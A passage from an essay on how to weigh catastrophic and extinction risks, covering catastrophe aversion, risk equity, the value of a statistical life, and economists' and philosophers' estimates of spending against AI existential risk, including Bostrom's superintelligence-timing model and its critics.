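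The meaning of "at once" is also unclear. Linnerooth-Buyer (1993), in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, asks what distinguishes an airline disaster from "the daily disaster on our highways". If all the deaths in a year count together, road deaths are also a catastrophe, with 36,640 victims. With an exponent of 1.2, the imaginary catastrophe is then about six times as bad as the year's road deaths, instead of 51 times.

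Linnerooth-Buyer also separates two dislikes that people often confuse. In a group of 1,000, each person might face a separate 1 in 1,000 risk of dying, as people with high cholesterol do, or a single event might have a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing them all. Someone may prefer the separate risks because they hate large death tolls, or because they hate having a single chance event decide whether everyone lives or dies. She thinks the second attitude may be easier to defend, since the first seems to value a life more when others die at the same time.

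### Sharing a danger equally

Most people think it unfair for one person to bear a risk that others could share. In *Equity and Public Risk* (1980), Ralph Keeney proved that this preference for sharing risk conflicts with catastrophe aversion.

Suppose two workers have to do a job that carries a 20 per cent risk of death. If one does it all, there is a 20 per cent chance of one death and no chance of two. If they share it and each runs an independent 10 per cent risk, there is an 18 per cent chance of exactly one death and a 1 per cent chance of two. The expected number of deaths is 0.2 in both cases, but sharing the job makes it possible for both workers to die.

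In general, let the two risks be *p* and *q*, with a fixed sum *s*. The chance that both die is *pq*, and the chance that exactly one dies is *s* − 2*pq*. Since *f*(1) = 1, the badness is

(*s* − 2*pq*) + *pq* × *f*(2) = *s* + *pq* × (*f*(2) − 2).

If the sum of the two risks is fixed, their product *pq* is largest when they are equal. Equalising them is therefore an improvement only if *f*(2) is below 2, meaning two deaths together are less than twice as bad as one. Someone averse to catastrophe thinks *f*(2) is above 2.

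The proof assumes that the risks are independent. If the workers toss a coin and the loser does the whole job, each has a 10 per cent risk before the toss, and they cannot both die. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (2017) extends the result to linked risks and derives the conditions under which the conflict remains.

The coin toss doesn't satisfy people who also want equal *outcomes*, because one worker may die while the other goes home. Those people should prefer a shared fate. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly and know that one of four aircraft is defective. If each takes a different aircraft, one of them is certain to die. If they fly together, there is a 1 in 4 chance that all four die, but then none of them will be left to grieve. He thought they should fly together. The American president and vice-president have reason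 to travel separately, since the country needs one of them to survive. Both choices seem sensible, which suggests that no single curve suits every group.

Keeney's conflict hardly arises with a catastrophe that would kill everyone, because everybody already runs the same risk of dying in it.

### What people choose when asked

Experimenters have often asked people to choose between such risks as if they were officials. Rheinberger and Treich tabulate 19 results from these studies. Thirteen point to catastrophe acceptance, three to catastrophe aversion, and three are mixed.

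Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes questioned 222 people about the London Underground in 1995. Of these, 67 per cent thought 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents were worse than the same number in a single accident, while 20 per cent thought the single accident was worse. In an American study from 1984, more than 70 per cent of several hundred students chose to reduce accidents that kill one person instead of accidents that kill 300, although targeting the large accidents would have cut expected deaths by 10 per cent. Blame may partly explain these preferences, as participants in another experiment said that the authorities should answer for a series of small accidents, but that a rare large one was bad luck.

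Some of the evidence for catastrophe acceptance is weaker than it looks. Robin Keller and Rakesh Sarin asked 53 people to divide a scarce serum among 100 islanders threatened by a disease. Equal doses would leave each islander with a 10 per cent risk of death. Giving all the serum to the 50 northerners would leave them with a 5 per cent risk and the southerners with 15 per cent. Both plans had ten expected deaths, and 52 of the 53 participants chose equal doses. This counts as catastrophe acceptance because equal doses make the death toll more variable, but the standard deviation is 3.00 instead of 2.96, a difference too small to explain the choice. The participants also said which plan was fairer, and their answers matched their choices almost perfectly.

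People's choices also depend on how the outcomes are worded. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked participants to choose between two programmes to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. One had a certain result, and the other was a gamble with a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. When they described the certain result as 400 deaths, 78 per cent of participants chose the gamble. When they described it as 200 people saved, 72 per cent chose the certain result. James Druckman later stated both the deaths and the lives saved, and 43 per cent chose the certain result.

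The three results that point to aversion are also mixed in quality. In the first, from 1982, 100 of 118 people preferred the certain death of one unidentified person in a group of 100 to a separate 1 in 100 risk for each member. But when Keller and Sarin repeated the question, 42 of 53 people preferred the separate risks. In the second, 22 senior French officials showed strong aversion, but their responsibility for local safety may have affected their answers. The third was about nuclear accidents, which people dread for reasons other than the number of deaths.

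All these choices were hypothetical, and most concerned fewer than 1,000 people. They are reasonable evidence that the public doesn't generally want extra spending to prevent train crashes merely because the victims die together, but poor evidence of how people would weigh millions of deaths, because such numbers are hard to take in. Experiments on *psychophysical numbing* found that participants cared less about saving a given number of lives as the number in danger grew. This reaction would make *f* concave, but hardly anyone would defend it as a principle.

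### Counting each life once

The argument for weighing accidents in proportion to the number of people they kill is that each person loses just as much by dying with 999 others as by dying alone. Suppose a government can either remove a 1 in 100 annual chance of an accident that would kill 1,000 people or prevent 12 separate deaths a year. On average, removing the risk would save ten people a year, so an official who chose it because those deaths would come together would let two more people die each year. The psychologist Sarah Lichtenstein and her colleagues therefore thought that officials should simply save as many lives as they can.

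Economists can reach the same conclusion by asking how much people would pay for their own safety. If each of 1,000 people runs a 1 in 1,000 risk of dying and cares only about surviving, they will pay the same to remove the risk whether they would die separately or all together. Linnerooth-Buyer points out that this depends on their caring only about survival, but they may also care about what would happen to their town.

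Cass Sunstein argues for giving very large losses extra weight. He compares a one-in-a-million chance that 200 million people die, a 50 per cent chance that 400 die, and the certain death of 200. Each has 200 expected deaths, but he would address the one-in-a-million risk first. Two hundred million people were about two-thirds of the American population when he wrote, and he thinks losing them would harm society far more than a million times as much as losing 200. This seems right. Schools and hospitals keep running after a fatal car crash, but if two-thirds of a country died, many survivors would lose their food, power and medical care, and some would die as a result.

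Someone who favours the straight line can answer that these are further harms to add to the calculation, with the later deaths increasing *n* and the ruined schools and hospitals counted separately. This is tidier but leads to much the same practical conclusion, because counting only a catastrophe's immediate victims makes it look too small in comparison with road deaths. Neither approach justifies giving extra weight to a plane crash that kills 200 people, since the rest of society carries on much as before. The Dutch safety line, which made large industrial accidents count for more from ten deaths upwards, therefore needs some other defence.

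*Germline gene editing and the precautionary principle* offers a different reason for extra weight, that being safe from disaster may be good in itself. It compares two otherwise identical societies, one of which is surrounded by meteors that could destroy it at any moment, though its inhabitants don't know this. Many people would call the safer society better off even if no meteor ever struck. But they may think so because they are imagining an impact, and the expected loss already includes the probability of an impact.

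### When nobody is left

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100 per cent. He expected most people to think the greater difference lay between peace and the first war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater.

Counting deaths cannot justify this. In a population of 8.2 billion, the first war kills about 8.1 billion people and the second kills 82 million more. If harm is proportional to deaths, the step from peace to the first war is 99 times as bad as the step from the first war to the second. A convex *f* of the form *n*^*γ* would make the second step worse only if *γ* were above about 69, the point at which 0.99^*γ* falls below one half. Nobody has proposed an exponent close to that for accidents.

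Parfit's reason was that the second war, unlike the first, would leave no survivors to rebuild, so it would also end humanity's future. Civilisation began only a few thousand years ago, and the Earth may remain habitable for at least another billion years, so most of human history could still be to come. Parfit thought that some people would see the greatest loss as the happiness of everyone who would have lived, while others would care more about what those people might have achieved in the sciences, the arts and the search for a just society.

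If this is right, no number of ordinary road deaths is equivalent to extinction. At 1.16 million deaths a year, crashes would take about 7,000 years to kill as many people as are now alive, but new generations would be born throughout that time. Parfit's argument is about the loss of humanity's future, which could happen without many people dying at once. If everyone became infertile tomorrow, for example, humanity would lose that future even if nobody died early.

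Most people do not share Parfit's ranking at first. In a study published in 2019, Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber put similar comparisons to about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States. Participants wanted to prevent extinction but did not generally think it uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe from which humanity could recover. More of them thought it uniquely bad when the researchers asked them to consider the long-term consequences. This suggests that many had been thinking only about the people who would be killed, though it doesn't prove that Parfit was right.

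A philosophical objection is that only people who exist, or who will exist whatever we do, can count. Jan Narveson put the underlying idea this way: we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. Someone who is never born does not miss being alive. On this view, the second war is worse than the first mainly because it kills another 82 million people and ends projects that the dead had hoped others would continue.

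The view has awkward consequences of its own. Suppose a country uses up its soil and water, and its people are miserable 200 years later. A more careful policy would have changed who met whom and when they had children, so quite different people would have been born. The country has therefore made nobody worse off than they would otherwise have been, and none of the victims would have existed whatever it did. If the only people who count are those who will exist whatever we do, the victims' misery is no objection to the policy, yet most of us think it is a serious one. Some philosophers reply that people count if they will exist as a result of what we do, but that failing to create them is no loss. This explains what is wrong with ruining the soil without counting the loss of future generations against extinction. But these philosophers then have to explain why a miserable life counts against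 creating someone if a happy life does not count in favour.

Philosophers have not settled this dispute, but the comparison with road deaths does not depend on it. Even if Narveson is right, extinction would kill 8.2 billion people, so Gowers's calculation of the expected lives saved does not change.

### Predictable and unpredictable lives

If each life counts once, governments and companies should take as much care over a 1 in 1,000 chance of 1,000 deaths as over one certain death, provided the precautions cost the same and work equally well. Lipsitch, Evans and Cotton-Barratt (2017), in *Underprotection of Unpredictable Statistical Lives Compared to Predictable Ones*, argue that they usually take less care over the small chance of many deaths. A *statistical life* is one expected death among people nobody can name in advance. Statistical lives are predictable when we know roughly how many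 people will die, as we do on the roads, and unpredictable when a decision will most likely harm nobody but has a small chance of killing many.

One of their reasons is that common methods of estimating low probabilities tend to underestimate them, as when a company relies on its own short and uneventful accident record.

Their other main reason is that ignoring such a risk can pay. Limited liability provides a simple example. Suppose that one company's product reliably kills one person a year, and that a court makes it pay $1 million for each death. The company has reason to spend up to $1 million a year on preventing the death. A second company runs a laboratory with a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of an accident that would kill 1,000 people. The expected compensation is also $1 million a year. But if the second company is worth only $50 million, it cannot lose more than that, so its expected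 loss is

$50,000,000 × 1/1,000 = $50,000 a year.

Its owners have a financial reason to spend only a twentieth as much on safety, even if they estimate the probability correctly and the expected number of deaths is the same.

Competition further discourages laboratories from taking precautions. A laboratory that skips them has about a 99 per cent chance of getting through ten years without an accident, and during that time it can charge less than a careful rival. The rival may go out of business before anyone learns which of them was right. Managers who expect to leave in a few years have even less reason to pay for safety.

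When a disaster would harm everybody, each company or country also gains by leaving the precautions to others. Manfred Milinski and colleagues studied this problem on a small scale in 2008. They gave each of six players €40 and ten opportunities to contribute to a common fund. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept the money they had left. If not, there was a 90 per cent chance that all of them would lose everything. If every player had contributed €2 each time, each would have kept €20, compared with an average of €4 if nobody contributed. Only five of the ten groups reached the target. Later experiments found that groups did much better when the players could talk to one another, which gives some reason for hope about treaties.

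Lipsitch and colleagues argue that none of these reasons justifies the difference, and that there is no ethical reason to treat unpredictable statistical lives differently from predictable ones. People underestimate the probability because it is hard to estimate, but that does not make the possible victims less important. The financial incentives make neglect rational for the company, but neglect harms everyone else, so Lipsitch and colleagues call underprotection a *market failure*.

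They add that deaths unpredictable for one company may be predictable for society, much as the towns' small risks from one chemical added up to an almost certain death. If 1,000 laboratories each have a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people, the country can expect about one such accident a year. A government could require every laboratory to buy liability insurance, one of the remedies Lipsitch and colleagues propose. The insurer would have to charge for the whole expected loss and would have a reason to inspect the laboratories.

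This works for accidents that society survives. Nobody can pool many separate chances of human extinction, and nobody would be left to pay or collect on an insurance policy. Rheinberger and Treich doubt that courts could hear the claims even after a smaller catastrophe. Governments would have to prevent such risks directly.

The only good reason to spend less on an unpredictable risk is that precautions against it lack the record of success that road safety measures have. This is a reason to prefer spending that does more good, and it would apply equally to an untested road sign.

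Society does not always neglect unpredictable deaths, as spending on British train safety and American counterterrorism shows. Lipsitch and colleagues claim only that predictable lives *usually* get more care. To predict what will happen in a particular case, we also need to know how people react to rare dangers.

### Neglect and dread

Most people who are told that an event has a small probability give it more weight than the figure warrants. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues found in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004) that people give such events too little weight when they have to learn the odds for themselves. In one problem, participants could accept a certain loss of 3 points or take a 10 per cent chance of losing 32. Of those who read these figures, 64 per cent chose the certain loss. The others learned about the options by pressing buttons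 to see sample results for as long as they liked, and only 28 per cent of them chose the certain loss.

Part of the reason is that they stopped early. Participants typically drew about 15 samples, or seven or eight from each option. The chance of drawing seven times without seeing a 10 per cent event is

0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48,

so nearly half the people who drew that many would never have seen the large loss. Craig Fox and Liat Hadar argued in 2006 that such sampling error explained the result, and that people did not underweight the events they had seen. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, defended the view that there is more to it than sampling error. A 2018 meta-analysis by Dirk Wulff and colleagues covered more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. They found that small samples were the largest cause of the difference, but that some of it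 remained when sampling error was almost absent.

Sampling error alone would be enough to make people neglect real catastrophes. A person who lives for 80 years will probably never see an event that happens once in 500 years, and cannot ask for more samples as a participant in a laboratory can. Drivers also learn little from their own safe journeys, but road agencies can add up the experience of a whole country.

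People can also ignore an event's consequences when its probability is low enough. This cutoff is like Buffon's threshold, except that nobody has chosen it deliberately. *High impact low probability events* reports that homeowners on flood plains often go without insurance. If they have decided that a flood will not happen, they have no reason to consider how much damage one would do.

Dread has the opposite effect. In 2001 Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid either a $20 penalty or a painful electric shock. As the chance rose from 1 per cent to 99 per cent, the typical answer rose from $1 to $18 for the penalty, but only from $7 to $10 for the shock. The shock frightened people so much that they gave little weight to its probability, and they would pay seven times as much to avoid a 1 per cent chance of it as to avoid the same chance of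 the penalty.

Fear of this kind can kill people. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this led to about 1,500 extra deaths on American roads over the following 12 months, several times the number of passengers killed on the four hijacked planes.

Which reaction prevails depends largely on whether people have a vivid example in mind, especially a recent one. According to *High impact low probability events*, people commonly neglect a rare danger before a disaster and overestimate it afterwards. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, people living near a Chinese nuclear power station thought an accident there much more likely than before and found the risk much less acceptable. The type of danger matters too. Rheinberger and Treich contrast an experiment on nuclear accidents, in which participants were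 averse to catastrophe, with one on road accidents, in which they were accepting of it. People have little control over nuclear accidents but feel they have a good deal over road accidents.

Sunstein argues that rich countries spend too much on dreaded but improbable dangers, while the judge Richard Posner argues that governments do too little about catastrophes. Both can be right, because people overreact to plane crashes and terrorist attacks, which they have seen on the news, and neglect disasters that have never happened. The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener calls this neglect *unavailability*, since people have no memories of such disasters to judge them by. He thinks films about asteroids and frozen cities do not help much because audiences treat them as entertainment.

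## Putting a price on catastrophic risk from everyday choices

If people swing between neglecting and dreading rare disasters, their reactions are a poor guide to how much a government should spend on preventing one. Economists try to estimate this amount from people's choices about small, familiar risks. They start from much the same behaviour as the argument from everyday deaths, but they also consider what people gain by taking a risk, and they put a very high price on catastrophe.

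### The value of a statistical life

Suppose that two jobs are alike except that one carries an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year and pays $1,420 more. If workers are only just willing to take the dangerous job, the *value of a statistical life* (VSL) is

$1,420 ÷ 1/10,000 = $14.2 million.

Ten thousand such workers would together receive $14.2 million for a danger that kills an average of one of them a year. Shoppers provide the same kind of evidence when they pay extra for a safer car. None of these people has put a price on their own life, and hardly any would agree to die for $14.2 million.

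The example uses the current American figure for the value of a statistical life (VSL). The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) sets the VSL at $14.2 million for analyses with 2025 as their base year, up from $9.1 million for 2012, because prices and real incomes have risen. The estimate is rough, since wages reflect many things besides danger, as Otway and Cohen found when they re-examined Starr's mining figures.

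Officials use the VSL to decide which safety measures are worth their cost. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, who writes online as EJT, describes the procedure in a comic monologue that he admits is slightly simplified. Someone proposes wider lanes on an expressway. Officials estimate the cost, divide it by the number of lives they expect the plan to save, and approve the plan if the cost per life saved is no more than the VSL. A $20 million plan passes if it is expected to save two lives but fails if it is expected to save only one.

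At $14.2 million a life, a micromort costs $14.20. The average American's road risk of 107 micromorts a year therefore costs about $1,520 a year, or a little over $4 a day. A commuter who drives to a job that pays $200 a day is behaving just as we would expect of someone who minds that risk and thinks the job is worth it. The whole year's road deaths come to

36,640 × $14.2 million ≈ $520 billion,

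which is roughly what it would be worth to Americans to be rid of them. So the behaviour that supposedly shows indifference to death implies a large price for avoiding it. A catastrophe with a 1 in 9,300 annual chance of killing every American has the same expected deaths, so on this method preventing it would also be worth $520 billion a year.

### Jones on extinction risk from AI

The economist Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, takes a round VSL of $10 million. Avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is then worth

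0.01 × $10,000,000 = $100,000 a person,

which is more than a year's output per head in the United States, about $85,000. The $100,000 pays for the rest of a person's life, so it needn't come out of one year's income. Spread over 20 years it is $5,000 a year, or about 6 per cent of output.

Jones uses the Covid-19 pandemic to check whether such sums are realistic. The disease carried a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent, and Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP in reduced economic activity to limit it. Many experts think the risk of catastrophe from AI over the next decade is at least as high. Jones is cautious about the comparison because the pandemic was short and he sees little sign that 4 per cent was the right amount. Assuming a mortality rate of 0.44 per cent, he and two colleagues calculated in 2020 that society would be willing to pay 28 per cent of a year's GDP to avoid all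 the pandemic's deaths.

What society would pay to remove a risk is only half the problem, because spending may not remove it. In Jones's model, a typical person chooses how much income to consume and how much to spend on safety over a period of ten years, at the end of which AI either kills everyone or doesn't. Let δ₀ be the risk if nobody spends anything, φ the share of it that spending could ever remove, and ξ the fraction of that removable share that one full year's GDP would eliminate. After society has spent *y* years' worth of GDP, the remaining risk is

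(1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀(1 − ξ)^*y*.

The baseline sets δ₀ at 1 per cent and both φ and ξ at one half. Spending can then remove at most half the risk, and each year's worth of GDP spent halves what remains of that half. These values are assumptions, since nobody has measured φ or ξ. The baseline gives no weight to future generations.

| Change to the baseline | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
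| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP eliminates only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| VSL of $5 million | 8.3 |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 |

Jones also ran ten million simulations with randomly drawn inputs, including initial risks from zero to 2 per cent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP a year. It was at least 1 per cent in about 65 per cent of the runs and zero in 33 per cent, mostly because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it.

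These recommendations fail the transport officials' test. Spending 15.8 per cent of $85,000 every year for ten years costs about $134,000 a person. According to Jones, it would lower the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent, so the cost of each expected death avoided is

$134,000 ÷ 0.0033 ≈ $40 million,

or four times the value he puts on a life. His own working reveals the same difficulty. He calculates that removing *all* the removable risk would be worth 60 per cent of one year's GDP, yet the baseline spends 158 per cent of a year's GDP to remove two-thirds of it.

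The cause seems to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 draft. Jones counts ten years of spending when he works out how far the risk falls, but only one year of lost consumption when he works out what the spending costs. If we charge for all ten years and change nothing else, the best level of spending at the baseline is zero. It becomes positive once the initial risk exceeds about 2.3 per cent. At an initial risk of 5 per cent, it is between 8 and 9 per cent of GDP a year.

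The correction doesn't show that society should ignore the risk. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question, and someone who accepts those answers can still defend very large spending. But his claim that a 1 per cent risk is enough depends on finding safety measures much cheaper than the ones he assumes. Spending 1 per cent of GDP on safety measures for ten years costs $8,500 a person. At $10 million a life, the measures would have to lower the risk of death by at least 0.085 percentage points, or about 1 in 1,200, to be worth the money.

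### Shulman and Thornley's cheaper programme

The case for spending to prevent catastrophes often rests on the vast number of people who might live in the future, as does Parfit's view of extinction. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley object that if future generations count in full, humanity should reduce the risk of extinction even if this demands extreme sacrifices from people alive today, and no democratic government could adopt such a policy. They argue that governments don't need this argument, because the ordinary cost-benefit analysis that officials already apply to roads implies much more spending on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. To this they would add whatever citizens are willing to pay out of concern for future people.

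As EJT reports their estimate, $32 billion a year would raise the chance of getting through the decade by 1 in 200. The cost is about $100 a year for each American. If failing to get through means that everyone dies, the programme avoids

341.8 million × 1/200 ≈ 1.7 million expected American deaths

for $320 billion over ten years. That is less than $190,000 a life, when the Department of Transportation was paying up to $11.8 million. The margin is so wide that the estimate could be far too optimistic without changing the verdict. At $11.8 million a life, the programme would still pass if it lowered the risk by only about 1 in 12,600 over the decade. And this counts no one outside the United States.

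Both papers use the same method, so this result differs from the corrected version of Jones's because they make different assumptions about how much a given sum would reduce the risk. Jones supposes that a year's American GDP, some $29 trillion, would lower it by a quarter of a percentage point. Shulman and Thornley expect a reduction of half a percentage point for about a hundredth of that amount, which makes each dollar well over a hundred times as effective. Some of the gap is reasonable, since their programme also covers nuclear war and pandemics, for which governments have some well-understood precautions, and a sensible government would buy the cheapest precautions first. But whether to spend 0.1 per cent of GDP, 10 per cent or nothing depends much more on this disagreement than on whether a life is worth $10 million or $14 million.

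Neither estimate of effectiveness comes from a record like that of seat belts. EJT replies that "guessing is not optional". A government that does nothing is guessing too, either that the risk is low or that nothing would help. He is right that refusing to estimate doesn't avoid the decision, but that doesn't mean every guess justifies spending $32 billion a year. The sensible way to use the 1 in 12,600 figure is to ask whether each measure could plausibly contribute its share.

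### From tiny risks to large ones

Economists measure the VSL on risks of roughly 1 in 10,000, and a 1 per cent risk is a hundred times larger. The economist Danial Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, gives a short derivation that shows what could go wrong. Let *u*(*w*) be how good life is for someone who earns *w*, with death counted as zero, and let *p* be the chance of dying. A worker is equally content with any combination of pay and danger for which

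(1 − *p*) × *u*(*w*) = constant.

If *p* rises slightly, *w* has to rise to make up for it. When *p* is small, the extra pay needed per unit of risk is

VSL = *u*(*w*) ÷ *u*′(*w*),

where *u*′(*w*) is the benefit of one more dollar. The VSL is therefore the slope of a curve at a point where the danger is close to zero, and the slope can be quite different elsewhere.

Multiplying a 1 per cent risk of death by a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million gives $100,000, and the error is probably modest. A person with 40 years left who consumes $56,000 a year, the American average that Jones uses, will consume about $2.2 million in total, more than twenty times that amount. But by the same multiplication, avoiding a 22 per cent risk would cost everything the person will ever consume. Nobody could pay that and survive, and giving up the last dollars would hurt far more than giving up the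 first. Jones allows for this by assuming that an extra dollar becomes four times as valuable when consumption halves. A reader who thinks the risk from AI is 20 or 50 per cent can't get a sensible budget by multiplying that risk by the VSL, though the budget will certainly be large.

### When everyone dies together

A government that adds up what each person would pay for their own safety assumes that human extinction is exactly as bad as eight billion separate deaths. In *Existential AI risk*, Judith Chevalier (2025), also an economist, questions whether society behaves as if that were true. Chevalier accepts Jones's main conclusion that society should invest significantly against the threat, then looks at asteroid impacts, an extinction risk on which governments already spend money.

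She puts the annual risk of an impact that would be fatal to the United States, or a substantial part of it, at 2.4 in a million. Her rough guess is that American efforts, including a 2022 mission that changed the path of a harmless asteroid, have halved this. Over ten years, the expected number of American lives saved is

0.0000012 × 10 × 340 million ≈ 4,100.

The cost was about $3 billion on a generous estimate, so the government spent roughly $0.75 million for each life. Jones's benchmark for the same ten-year horizon is $7.5 million. Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States, and other countries spend hardly anything.

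Chevalier offers several explanations. People may really think extinction is less bad than the sum of the individual deaths. They may also care a great deal but be unable to judge whether officials are doing enough about a very improbable event. In a 2023 survey, 60 per cent of American adults thought asteroid defence should be a top priority for NASA and only 9 per cent thought NASA should not do it, which supports the second explanation. Congress had told NASA in 2005 to find most of the large asteroids near the Earth, but then left the work largely unfunded for years. Taking the low budget as proof that Americans put a low value on avoiding extinction repeats Starr's mistake of assuming that people approve of whatever their society does.

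Her other explanation is that a country that pays for prevention can't keep the benefit to itself. A driver who buys a safer car protects mainly his own family, and a government that pays for a vaccine can give it to its own citizens first. A country that prevents human extinction saves everyone, so others can free-ride. This affects who will pay, but prevention may still be worth the price. If the United States paid for the whole of Shulman and Thornley's programme, saving American lives would alone justify the expense. With AI, the problem could be worse than free-riding. Chevalier points out that if rich countries accept costly limits on AI development, others may see an opportunity and take more risks, which would cancel some of the safety gained.

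Lashkari doubts that a government can choose safety spending separately, because most proposals for reducing the risk from AI would also affect how fast companies develop it. Much of the cost would therefore be delayed or lost benefits, which do not appear in a safety budget. He also notes that investment in AI was then about 1 per cent of American GDP, and that the country was spending between 0.6 and 1.2 per cent on limiting climate change, whose harms are easier to predict. Under Jones's baseline, the country would have spent about 16 times as much on making AI safe as it was investing in AI.

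He also asks what a cautious government should do if it does not trust any single estimate of the risk. One rule, which economists use to model *ambiguity aversion*, is to judge each policy by the worst of the plausible probabilities and choose the policy that comes out best. If the doubt is about the size of the risk, this rule would raise spending, because the government would plan for the highest plausible figure. But if it is also plausible that the spending would achieve nothing, then in the worst case the programme costs money without reducing the danger. Even a very cautious government therefore needs some evidence that its precautions work.

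### Bostrom and the deaths that would happen anyway

A risk of extinction, unlike the risk from driverless taxis, doesn't normally replace an older risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is an exception. It might kill everyone, but it might also cure the diseases of old age. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades if nothing changes. Bostrom therefore compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, rather than to Russian roulette.

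He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. After a successful launch, he assumes, everyone would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. Dividing 1 by 0.0007 gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. (Most deaths at that age have external causes such as accidents. With American road deaths alone, the figure would be over 9,000 years.) If the launch has a probability *p* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

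(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40.

Dividing by 1,400 and rearranging gives

*p* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 0.97.

By this measure, the risk is worth taking if the chance of extinction, *p*, is below 1 minus the ratio of the remaining years without the technology to the expected years with it. Even a 90 per cent chance of extinction would be worth taking. This result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If the technology only raised the expected years from 40 to 60, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33 per cent.

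The 97 per cent also depends on there being no third option. A patient who might die in surgery next week can ask whether a safer operation will be available next year, and Bostrom's later models allow for the same question. Let *m*₀ be the annual death rate now (1/40), *m*₁ the rate after success (1/1,400), and *r* the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. For someone who wants to live as long as possible, another year's wait is worthwhile roughly as long as

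*p* × *r* > *m*₀(1 − *p*) − *m*₁.

The left side is the fall in the risk of catastrophe during the year. The right side is the chance of dying before then and so missing a launch that would have succeeded, with a small allowance for the year of life lived while waiting. If research cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year, *r* is about 0.105 and the two sides are equal when *p* is about 0.19. Waiting is better if the risk is above 19 per cent, so the option to delay lowers the limit for an immediate launch from 97 per cent to 19 per cent.

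Bostrom then allows for people giving less weight to years in the distant future, and for life after a successful launch being better as well as longer. His formulas give the following results if the risk falls by 10 per cent a year.

| Model | Launch at once if risk is below | Best wait if risk is 20% now | Best wait if risk is 50% now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
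| Future years discounted at 3% a year | 15% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Discounted, and later life twice as good | 25% | None | 6.7 years |

At this rate of progress, the limit in the last model never rises above 34 per cent, however good life after the launch might be, because a larger benefit also makes it more worthwhile to wait for better odds of getting it. But if research cut the risk by only 1 per cent a year, the first model would favour an immediate launch at any risk below about 69 per cent, since people would die faster than the technology became safe.

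Most people would also refuse a coin toss that might either double their remaining years or kill them immediately. When Bostrom allows for this caution, the waits become somewhat longer. In another version, research goes fastest just after developers have a system capable enough to study directly, and the best plan is often to build that system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years. If researchers can test the system during the pause, they should launch sooner if it passes and later if it fails. Old and ill people have more reason than young and healthy people to want an early launch.

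### Objections to the surgery comparison

In this analysis, Bostrom considers only the interests of people who already exist, although the effect on people who might live later was central to much of his earlier work. He says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He also lists ways a pause could backfire, such as by driving the work into secret military programmes or hardening into a permanent ban.

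The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom argue for haste and then say, if challenged, that he was only working out what one moral view implies. That seems a little harsh, since the paper states the restriction in its subtitle and philosophers often study one view at a time. But Häggström is right that readers will remember the surgery analogy and forget that the argument only considers existing people.

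To test how much the condition matters, a critic in an online discussion of the paper suggested assuming that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. In the first model, if the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the best time to launch is after 9.4 years, when the risk is still 19 per cent. If people gave up a tenth of their expected years, they could wait nearly 20 years, by which time the risk would be about 6 per cent. Even a fairly small concern for people not yet born would therefore double the delay and cut the risk by two-thirds.

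Häggström's other main objection is about consent. A patient can agree to or refuse surgery, but launching superintelligence would put everyone at risk. Requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he proposes requiring the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He also doubts that people want what the model assumes. He thinks an ordinary person would accept less than a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. No one seems to have asked people this, and some who are elderly or dying might accept a good deal more. But the objection about consent doesn't depend on the exact figure, because anyone who took the gamble would force it on everyone else.

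The surgery comparison also hides what happens when a risk falls unevenly. In a footnote, Bostrom says that *p* can stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies at the launch. One critic noticed what follows. Suppose a launch were certain to kill 97 per cent of people and give the other 3 per cent 1,400 years each. Average life expectancy would be

0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years,

which is better than 40, so the launch passes. Hardly anyone would call that an operation on a patient. It is closer to killing most of the ward to treat the rest, and an average over everyone's years can't tell the two apart.

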